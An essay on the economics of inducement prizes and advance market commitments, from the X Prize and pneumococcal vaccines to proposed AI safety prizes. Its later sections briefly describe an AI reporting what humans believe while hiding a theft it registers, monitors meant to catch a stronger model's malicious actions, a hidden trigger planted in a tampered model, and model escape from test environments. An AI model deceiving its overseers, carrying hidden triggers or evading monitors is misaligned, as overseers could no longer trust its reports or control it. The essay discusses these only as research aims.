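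According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, 26 teams invested more than $100 million in total, an average of nearly $4 million each. If every team had an equal chance at the $10 million purse, that chance was worth about $385,000, so the average team spent ten times what its chance was worth.

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which each team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n equal teams compete for something worth V, each does best by spending V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n, which is always less than V. With 26 teams and a $10 million purse, each would spend about $370,000, for a total of $9.6 million. If the teams together spent $100 million, the model implies that winning was worth about $104 million to each of them, of which the purse made up only about a tenth.

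The winner gained much more than the purse. Richard Branson licensed the technology for his new company, Virgin Galactic, and AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner* quotes him as putting about $100 million into the venture, which was to have five larger vehicles. This was investment rather than profit, but it was the sort of deal a team could hope for. Losing teams could keep their designs and any reputation and sponsors they had gained. Some backers just wanted private spaceflight to happen. Allen spent roughly $25 million, so the purse alone would not have repaid him even if he had been certain of winning.

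Optimism could explain some of the rest. If each of 26 teams thinks it has a one in three chance of winning, their estimates add up to nearly nine winners.

The extra spending is a cost, though prize organisers like to present it as leverage, with $10 million drawing in $100 million. The leverage would still be ten to one even if the winner would have built the same spacecraft without the prize and the other 25 teams had spent $75 million on rockets that they then abandoned. In that case, the prize would have wasted most of the money. Measuring the benefit requires knowing what the prize made available that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and then subtracting what everyone spent. XPRIZE credits the prize with launching a $2 billion industry but offers no such comparison. The first product was also slow to arrive, since Branson expected in 2004 to fly within three years but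 did not fly until 2021.

### The DARPA Grand Challenges

DARPA had a better test of what its prize added because it ran the contest twice. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set out, and the best covered about seven miles. In June DARPA announced a second race with a $2 million prize, and applications rose from 106 to 195. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University won in six hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the next vehicle.

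These figures come from DARPA (2006), a report to Congress by an agency that had reason to call the race a success, but the distances are hard to dispute. The Stanford team formed in July 2004, a month after the announcement, which is stronger evidence that a prize started new work than anything known about Harrison or Mayer. But the team drew on an existing artificial intelligence laboratory and was sponsored in part by Volkswagen, so the prize redirected skills that other funding had built.

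DARPA also settled the rules for testing and disclosure in advance, both of which Harrison and the commissioners had quarrelled over. Its staff visited 118 teams and ran an eight-day qualifying event for 43 of them. They released the final route only two hours before the start, so nobody could prepare a vehicle for it. Each team had to write a technical paper that anyone could read.

DARPA spent $7.8 million running the second race, on top of the $2 million prize, so the prize made up about a fifth of the total cost.

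The truck maker Oshkosh had put technology from its entry into a military supply vehicle by January 2006. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. The race was meant to help meet Congress's goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but the armed forces came nowhere near it. DARPA acknowledged at the time that driving among people was a much harder problem than crossing an empty desert.

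### Prizes that nobody won

In 2007 XPRIZE and Google offered $30 million in prizes, including $20 million for the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. XPRIZE extended the deadline repeatedly and closed the contest in 2018 without a winner. It had paid five teams a total of $5.25 million in preset amounts for reaching intermediate goals. One entrant, the Israeli group SpaceIL, continued after the contest closed and crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019. Its mission cost about $100 million, five times the top prize, so the prize was probably too small unless a landing would also attract customers or donors.

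Failures like this are easy to overlook. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a short survey by a research group, describes most of the prizes in its summary table as awarded and none as having expired, although the Lunar prize had ended four years earlier. The survey took only 10 to 12 hours, and a quick search will mostly find prizes that somebody won.

Leaving a prize unawarded can be fair to contestants if the test is clear. XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion ended in a dispute because the finalists thought they had passed. The contest, for alternatives to chicken breast and fish fillet, opened in December 2020 with $15 million from ASPIRE, an Abu Dhabi government body. The top three teams were to receive $10 million of this. Partway through, the organisers gave ASPIRE a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' investment and licensing deals. Several of the better-known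 companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, withdrew in early 2023. Contestants told AgFunderNews that no company seeking venture capital could accept the clause (*XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand*).

Six teams reached the final in July 2024, and in September XPRIZE told them that nobody had won. Four of them replied publicly that they had passed every pass/fail test, and that under the rules the three highest scorers among the teams that did so would win. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, said that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score. XPRIZE pointed to the small print, which gave the judges "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

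The judges may have been right about the food. But if they applied a threshold that the entrants had not seen, the finalists had a fair complaint, much like Harrison's about the conditions of 1765. The case also provides what Khan's argument about trust lacked, which is examples of companies that a change of terms drove away. Two of the finalists' representatives said they would not have entered had they known.

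One finalist also said teams had diverted resources into products made for the judges rather than for shoppers. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could make the food less pleasant to eat. This is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. XPRIZE's *Update on FTNB* says the organisation paid $3 million at the semifinal stage.

### The Longitude Prize on antibiotic resistance

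In 2014 Nesta revived the name of the longitude reward for a prize on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Nesta wanted a quick, cheap test that doctors could use to decide whether a patient needed an antibiotic and which one. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Rapid UTI test wins £8m Longitude Prize on Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that more than 250 teams entered. The winner received £8 million, although the scheme is often called a £10 million prize. The Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won in June 2024 with the PA-100, a machine for urinary infections that detects bacteria in 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic within 45.

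The Longitude Prize on AMR's profile of its winner, *Sysmex Astrego AB*, traces the winning technology to a laboratory at Uppsala University and credits the prize with turning the researchers towards a commercial product. This is plausible, because they entered in 2015, two years before they founded the company. *Winners of the £8m Longitude Prize on AMR announced* (2024), from Challenge Works, which ran the prize, goes too far in crediting the prize with the creation of the technology.

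The award did not bring the test into routine use. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, had already declined to recommend it for routine use because there was too little evidence, in its 2023 draft guidance *Point of care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing*. NICE kept that position in the 2026 edition. The machine is nevertheless the only approved device of its kind on the market, according to the review *Point of care antimicrobial susceptibility testing*.

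Evidence on whether the PA-100 helps patients began to appear two years after the award. *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription* (Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 114 urine samples for which doctors saw a PA-100 result with 85 for which they did not. The share of cases treated with fosfomycin, the usual first choice in Madrid, fell from 65.9 to 37.7 per cent, largely because the test found that a fifth of the infections were resistant to the drug. Overall antibiotic prescribing also fell, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The researchers did not follow up the patients to see whether the changes in treatment cured them.

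*Real-world evaluation of a rapid point-of-care urine analyser Sysmex PA-100* (Murphy, Outteridge and colleagues, 2026) found that the machine detected 64 per cent of infections at a London clinic, compared with 84 per cent in earlier studies. The study had just 22 samples, some of them outside the machine's intended use, so the figure is very uncertain. A much better test, a randomised trial registered with ISRCTN (2026), began enrolling women in England in April 2026, with a target of 984. It will measure antibiotic use and recovery, and is due to end in December 2027, three and a half years after the prize money was awarded.

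### The carbon removal prize

XPRIZE designed its carbon removal prize to reward methods that could scale. In 2021 the Musk Foundation put up $100 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air or the oceans. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes in a year and make a credible case that they could one day remove a billion tonnes a year. More than 1,300 teams entered. XPRIZE paid out $20 million early, to student teams and to 15 projects that received $1 million each, so small entrants didn't have to wait four years for money.

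In April 2025 the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on farmland in India. The rock reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rainwater and stores it. As payment for 1,000 tonnes, the prize would come to $50,000 a tonne, so the judges were clearly paying for the prospect of growth. No trial in 2025 could establish how much a method would remove at a million times the scale, whereas a voyage to Barbados could show whether a watch met the Longitude Prize's standard.

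### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or top up the price of, a future product that meets a set specification. The sponsor pays as people use the product, whereas the sponsor of a prize usually pays once, when a judge declares a winner, whether or not anyone uses the invention. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed these commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect countries that cannot pay much.

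Its main purpose is to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a factory costs $300 million to build, will make 300 million doses, and has running costs of $2 a dose. The company needs $3 a dose to break even. But once the factory is built, selling at any price above $2 is better than leaving it idle, so a powerful buyer can bargain the price down towards $2. A company that foresees this will build a smaller factory or none. A contract that fixes the price before construction removes this risk.

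Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to try the idea on vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. It published minimum technical standards, and companies then bid for ten-year supply contracts. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* that each company's share of the fund depended on what fraction of the expected need, 200 million doses a year, it promised to supply. If the fund had simply paid a subsidy on each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could eventually have collected all of it.

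Pfizer and GSK each initially promised 30 million doses a year. For its early doses, each received a top-up of $3.50 on top of a base price of at most $3.50.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund | 30/200 × $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses with the top-up, at $7.00 | $225 million ÷ $3.50 | 64 million |
| Doses over ten years | 30 million × 10 | 300 million |
| Proportion with the top-up | 64 ÷ 300 | 21% |
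| Average price over the contract | $3.50 + ($225 million ÷ 300 million) | $4.25 |

The company takes the risk that its vaccine will fail or cost more to make than expected, and much of the risk that countries will order too little. The donors pay no top-up if nobody meets the specification, but they risk setting the price too high. The top-up comes early so that the company can recover the cost of its factory, and the cap holds the price down afterwards. Gavi and the countries pay the base price from other money, and this made up most of the cost. In 2019, only $74 million of the $448 million Gavi spent on the vaccine came from the commitment.

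### What the vaccine commitment achieved

According to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*, the annual number of doses rose from 7 million in 2010 to 161 million in 2019 and totalled just over a billion across those ten years. Precision Vaccinations (2021) gives a figure of 139 million for 2020, the scheme's last year. By 2018 the vaccine was reaching 48 per cent of eligible children in the 73 countries covered. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 700,000 lives were saved.

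That is the benefit of the vaccine, and the dispute is over how much of it the commitment caused. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, concede that "we lack a valid counterfactual". They instead compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

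The comparison depends on the start date. Kremer and colleagues count from 2008 for pneumococcus, but American regulators had approved the first vaccine of this type in 2000. Counting from 2000 would turn a five-year lead into a delay. The later date makes sense because the first vaccine didn't cover the strains common in poorer countries. But a single comparison vaccine, with different makers and different demand, cannot settle the matter.

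Gavi's final evaluation used three comparison vaccines and interviews with 71 experts. It found that the commitment had increased supply and probably coverage, though demand might have been high anyway. It found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines, which is unsurprising because suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors pledged.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is much more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that 82 per cent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, that the donors set the price without knowing what production cost, and that the two companies built only enough capacity for their contracts. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically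 for lower income countries* (2020) reports that the Serum Institute of India agreed in June 2020 to supply its own version at $2 a dose. That was 43 per cent below the original base price, and a larger cut than Pfizer and GSK had made in ten years.

Kremer and colleagues reply that a donor should set the price too high rather than too low, because the lives lost if a company refuses to take part far outweigh the money saved. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal, although that threshold depends on how else the donor would use the savings. They also accept that at least one of the two companies would probably have taken less. Their argument justifies a generous opening price better than it justifies the slow decline in price afterwards. The Serum Institute, whose entry finally brought the price down, had also received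 substantial push funding.

The pilot therefore tested the easier use of the idea, getting companies to build factories for a product that nearly exists. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. When the product is distant, the donor may not know enough to write a good specification. Kremer and colleagues would then have the countries pay part of the price, so that donors do not spend money on something that meets the specification but nobody wants. Reserving money for later entrants, as the pilot did, also does more harm when the product is distant, because it weakens the incentive to be first.

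### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier applies the idea to a less mature product. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey set it up in 2022 and pledged $925 million to buy carbon removal by 2030. It pays some young companies in advance for small amounts of removal, knowing they may never deliver, and these payments are closer to push funding. It signs contracts with more developed companies to pay for each tonne delivered. In 2023, for example, it agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million for 112,000 tonnes, or about $470 a tonne. Charm turns plant waste into an oil and pumps it underground.

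Unlike the vaccine scheme, Frontier has no common price and no cap on what sellers may charge later. It hopes early sales will help companies get the cost below $100 a tonne. Without a cap, buyers will benefit from lower costs only if sellers compete or later contracts require lower prices. Deliveries under the Charm contract run until 2030, so in 2026 it is too early to know whether Frontier's purchase commitments have brought costs down.

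## Prizes for AI safety, proposed and tried

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Most of the money for it is push funding, paid as grants and company salaries. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (February 2022) set out questions whose answers would help funders spend more money well. The appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, includes the question of which alignment result would merit a $1 billion prize. Karnofsky thought funders would be keen to back such a prize if it were well designed, but he expected that defining the goal tightly enough to prevent false wins and then judging the entries would take a lot of work.

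### Four contests

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran one of the first sizeable contests in early 2022. The problem was how to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what its internal calculations register. For example, an AI might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, a person who checks the footage will mark the answer "the diamond is safe" as correct. Training on such answers may produce an AI that reports what a human viewer would believe, even when its calculations reflect the theft. Entrants had to propose a training method that avoided this, and the judges looked for cases in which each method would fail.

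The center offered up to $50,000 for a proposal and received 197. By its own account it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It gave them for promising ideas, as nobody had solved the problem.

The Inverse Scaling Prize also opened in 2022 and had a more objective test, which made it easier to pick winners. Larger language models usually do better than small ones, and the organisers wanted tasks on which they do worse, since these might give warning of faults that grow with scale. They ran each entry on models of increasing size to see whether the scores fell. They awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each from a $250,000 purse, but none of the larger prizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tried the eleven winning tasks on a bigger model and found that only four still showed the effect.

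AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for work on either of two problems, but warned that most prizes would be far smaller. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. The other was corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to the AI Alignment Awards results, the largest prize was $16,000. Some readers of the announcement had objected that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look suspicious to established machine-learning researchers.

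The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SafeBench, a competition that rewarded work that was easier to assess, namely new benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. CAIS's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that the center paid a total of $250,000 to eight winners, including three first prizes of $50,000 each. One first prize went to Cybench, which measures how well models can hack.

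| Contest | Largest prize on offer | Entries | Largest prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $50,000 | 197 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $100,000 | About 100 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $100,000 | 118 | $16,000 |
| SafeBench | $50,000 | Nearly 100 | $50,000 |

Only SafeBench, a contest for ways to measure problems rather than solve them, paid its top prize. All four contests also offered far less money than Karnofsky had in mind, so they are poor evidence of what a very large prize would attract.

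### The cost of an hour of research

In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to estimate what a very large purse would buy. It started from the Millennium Prizes, which since 2000 have offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous mathematical problems. The calculation runs as follows:

1. People have spent about 1 million hours on one of the seven, the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.
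2. If the other six attracted as much work, the total is 7 million hours over roughly 20 years, or 350,000 a year.
3. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract half a year's worth of that work, or one fortieth of the total, which is 175,000 hours.
4. A $1 billion purse divided by 175,000 hours is about $5,700 an hour. If $100 million attracted just as much work, the cost would be about $570.

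There is an estimated 5 per cent chance of a much better outcome, in which the prize attracts 1.75 million hours, a quarter of the Millennium total. The cost then falls to $570 an hour for the larger purse and $57 for the smaller.

Nearly all of these inputs are guesses. The figure of 1 million hours comes from Superlinear, a prize platform, and Rethink Priorities multiplied it by seven. The researcher relied on their own judgement, after about 16 hours of work, for the fractions and for the idea that a tenth of the money might attract the same effort. The firmest number, the 3.1 million hours people had already spent on AI safety, comes from yearly headcounts. The middling outcome would add between 5 and 6 per cent to that total.

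The comparison with the Millennium Prizes is a bad one, as the researcher later accepted. The seven prizes total $7 million, so the same method values the work at $1 an hour, which no mathematician would work for. People worked on these problems for the interest and prestige long before anyone offered money, and Grigori Perelman turned down the $1 million for proving the Poincaré conjecture. An alignment prize could not count on researchers already being drawn to the problem in this way.

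Another problem with pricing a prize by the hour is that the funder pays only if somebody wins. If a $100 million prize has a one in ten chance of producing a winner, its expected cost is $10 million plus the cost of running it, or about $57 an hour in the middle case. But an unclaimed prize might also damage the reputation of a young field, so Rethink Priorities did not count the unspent money as a clear saving. It suggested that very large salaries might work better. A researcher who costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $150 an hour, and the funder can be fairly sure of getting those hours.

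Rethink Priorities worried more about the choice of question than about the cost of a prize. A vague question could send many capable people to work on something unimportant and make alignment research look frivolous. It therefore wanted near-consensus among alignment researchers on any question, a survey of the people the prize was meant to attract, and criticism from a sceptic before launch. Its other large worry was that outsiders working on hard problems about advanced AI might discover ways to make AI more powerful instead of safer, and it had no good answer to this.

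### A milestone scheme for the European Union

In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) propose that the EU publish many smaller safety targets and make a milestone payment, a sum fixed in advance for reaching an intermediate goal, to the first developer to meet each one. One example of a target is a given level of accuracy when a user asks for facts. They argue that AI developers spend too little on safety because they keep much of the gain from more capable models but bear only part of the losses when a model causes harm.

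The scheme would also have to measure usefulness, since a model that produces no output is perfectly safe. It would have to deal with Goodhart's law too. If the safety test were a list of forbidden words, developers could train a model to avoid those words and still produce dangerous material. Rehse and colleagues would therefore use adversarial testing, in which some people try to make the model misbehave and others check whether they succeeded. Because the testers could keep inventing new questions, developers would have no fixed list to prepare for.

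They favour measuring usefulness through public comparisons such as Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models, and they call this difficult to game. That now looks too optimistic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will get a flattering result.

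The EU would also need to decide how much to pay. Developers know roughly what a milestone would cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues suggest a method called choice-matching:

1. The EU announces that it intends to commit substantial funding.
2. Developers register in advance, and only those that register can win the next milestone.
3. The EU asks a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. It also asks how much they would pay for an advanced AI chip.
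4. It matches each developer with another that named a similar reward, then sells it chips at the price the other developer gave.
5. It looks at the spread of minimum rewards and picks a sum large enough to bring in a reasonable number of competitors.

The matching works only if developers with expensive plans also value chips more. Suppose a developer needs €20 million, values a chip at €30,000, and must buy 1,000 chips at the matched price.

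| Reward it names | Chip price of the matched developer | Gain or loss on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (too low) | €20,000 | €10 million gain |
| €20 million (true) | €30,000 | None |
| €60 million (too high) | €45,000 | €15 million loss |

A developer that exaggerates the reward needed faces an unattractive price for the chips, as intended. Rehse and colleagues write that the opposite holds for a developer that names too small a reward, which would mean that it gets a bargain. In this simple form, the method gives developers a reason to name too small a reward, and the EU might then set one that nobody finds worth pursuing. The penalty for exaggerating also disappears if developers can decline the chips. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the method or collude, and they advise setting rewards on the high side when in doubt.

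### More money than grant-makers can assess

By 2026, supporters of pull funding had begun to put more emphasis on funders' limited capacity to assess grants. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the publication Transformer put the value of those pledges at $37.8 billion. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grant-making in AI safety. At the funder Coefficient Giving, three people assessed more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. Supporters of prizes argue that grant-making grows only as fast as funders can hire, whereas a prize lets a funder specify a result and pay whoever achieves it, including people it has never heard of.

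AI safety has a shortage of people to assess grants, but it is easy to overstate. If 30 per cent of the pledged money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year. At Coefficient Giving's ratio of staff to grant money, handling that would take 24 more people. That is a big increase for a small field, but funders could plausibly hire them within a few years. Prizes also need experts to write the conditions and judge the entries, and these are often the same people who would be good at assessing grants.

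In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney added a financial reason to pay later. If a donor's investments are growing fast, a prize paid some years from now could be more than twice as large as a grant made today. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects better returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, the researcher will value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now.

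### Which problems can a funder specify?

Delaney thinks prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner but anyone can check the solution. He finds compute verification the most promising of the areas he considers. This means checking what large collections of AI chips are doing. Countries could use it, for example, to confirm that others are keeping to an agreement. One proposal is to refit data centres so that they can run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a working device that meets set limits on cost and quality, or promise to buy a certain number, as donors did with the pneumococcal vaccine.

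He turns next to AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from an AI that has the wrong goals. A prize could be offered for a monitor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. These conditions are numerical, but meeting them would show only that the monitor works on the models tested.

Solutions to some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the hidden trigger in a model that the firm had tampered with. Jane Street knew the answer, so it could recognise a correct entry. But Delaney warns that methods in this field go out of fashion quickly, so a prize tied to one could be irrelevant within a year.

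He is much more pessimistic about alignment as a whole. He doubts that anyone can describe a solution in enough technical detail to write the prize conditions. A funder could instead offer billions of dollars and pay only when a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with high confidence, that someone had solved the problem. But he expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly. He also thinks AI policy is a poor fit for prizes, because people disagree about what good policy work looks like.

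Delaney also raises objections that apply even when the goal is clear. Competitors have a reason to hide early results, failed attempts and useful tools, so several teams may do the same work. Researchers without savings may be unable to work for years on the chance of a prize. He suggests making smaller payments along the way, on condition that teams share their findings, and combining prizes with grants. DARPA's driverless race required each team to publish a technical paper, so a sharing condition is workable. But grants bring back some of the assessment work that prizes were supposed to avoid.

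A late payment also depends on the funder still having the money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed alignment prizes among the projects it wanted to support, including one for making an image classifier almost impossible to fool. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November. Delaney therefore advises placing the money with an organization that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

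### Money paid and offered in 2026

A retroactive prize rewards useful work already done, so nobody has to write a specification. The Corrigibility Research Fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, about half on retroactive prizes and half on grants. Its unpaid manager, Max Harms, looks for good work himself, so researchers don't have to apply. He hopes the prospect of an award will get many people thinking about corrigibility for less than grants would cost.

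The fund planned to award $40,000 in prizes at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. It was only a few months old in September, so the prospect of winning can't have prompted much of the work eligible for the first round.

The Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 grant applications asking for about $2.5 million in total, and Harms gave $132,000 to eight of them. He thought many of the others deserved money too. At least in this area of AI safety, the shortage in 2026 was of money rather than of people to assess proposals.

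The same piece of work can win the fund's prizes more than once, as its value becomes clearer. One of Delaney's readers suggested doing this on a much larger scale. For each year, ten successive juries would judge who had done most to make things go well that year, and each jury would award $10 million. Covering ten years would take 100 awards and $1 billion. Repeated judging would reduce the effect of one jury's mistake, but some researchers would wait a decade for their money.

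A much larger offer in 2026 was for a service rather than a discovery. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is offering $5 million to $20 million to get leading AI companies to help inspect one another before they release new models. *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that SFC, which helps to arrange grants, can decline those whose risks seem to outweigh their benefits. The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million, so the full $20 million requires $10 million from others.

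In each inspection, an independent auditor would examine a company that agrees to be inspected, with a rival company working as a contractor to supply the staff, computing power and AI models that the auditor lacks. The inspectors would look for dangers such as theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. It is easier to verify that an inspection took place than that someone has solved alignment. It is harder to establish whether the inspection was thorough, and companies that inspect each other may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

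Government pressure may bring about some of this anyway. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If they do, the prize money will add something only where rivals give the auditors help they would otherwise lack.

### Judging safety research

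Delaney hopes that advanced AI will eventually help to judge prizes, which would spare scarce experts, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is about five percentage points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of them scored near chance and one below it.

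The estimated accuracy for humans was 77 per cent. If the labels are right, one expert choosing between two finalists would pick the wrong one nearly a quarter of the time. A majority vote of three experts with independent errors would be correct 87 per cent of the time (0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23). Real experts often share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. The test also used proposals for work that nobody had yet done. Finished work should be easier to judge, which favours retroactive prizes over contests for ideas.

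### Do well-specified problems still need prizes?

A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a problem with a clear numerical test, but AI systems are now good at such problems too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and excessive flattery of users, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

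This weakens the case for prizes where it had seemed strongest. If a company can measure a failure and set agents to work on it, a funder may get the same result sooner by paying for the computing time. A prize could still persuade companies to direct their agents at a neglected problem, but the winner might be the one with the most computing power. The experiment used small models and failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so it does not show how well agents would do with larger models or with failures that nobody has yet described. It also matters little for Delaney's favoured example, a verification device, which someone still has to manufacture and test in a data centre.

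AI agents also make it easier to enter a contest. The Alignment Research Center had to read 197 proposals when people wrote them, and a large purse could now attract thousands written by machines. The organisers could score most of them automatically if the contest had a numerical test. Otherwise human experts would have to read them, and a bigger purse would give them more to read.
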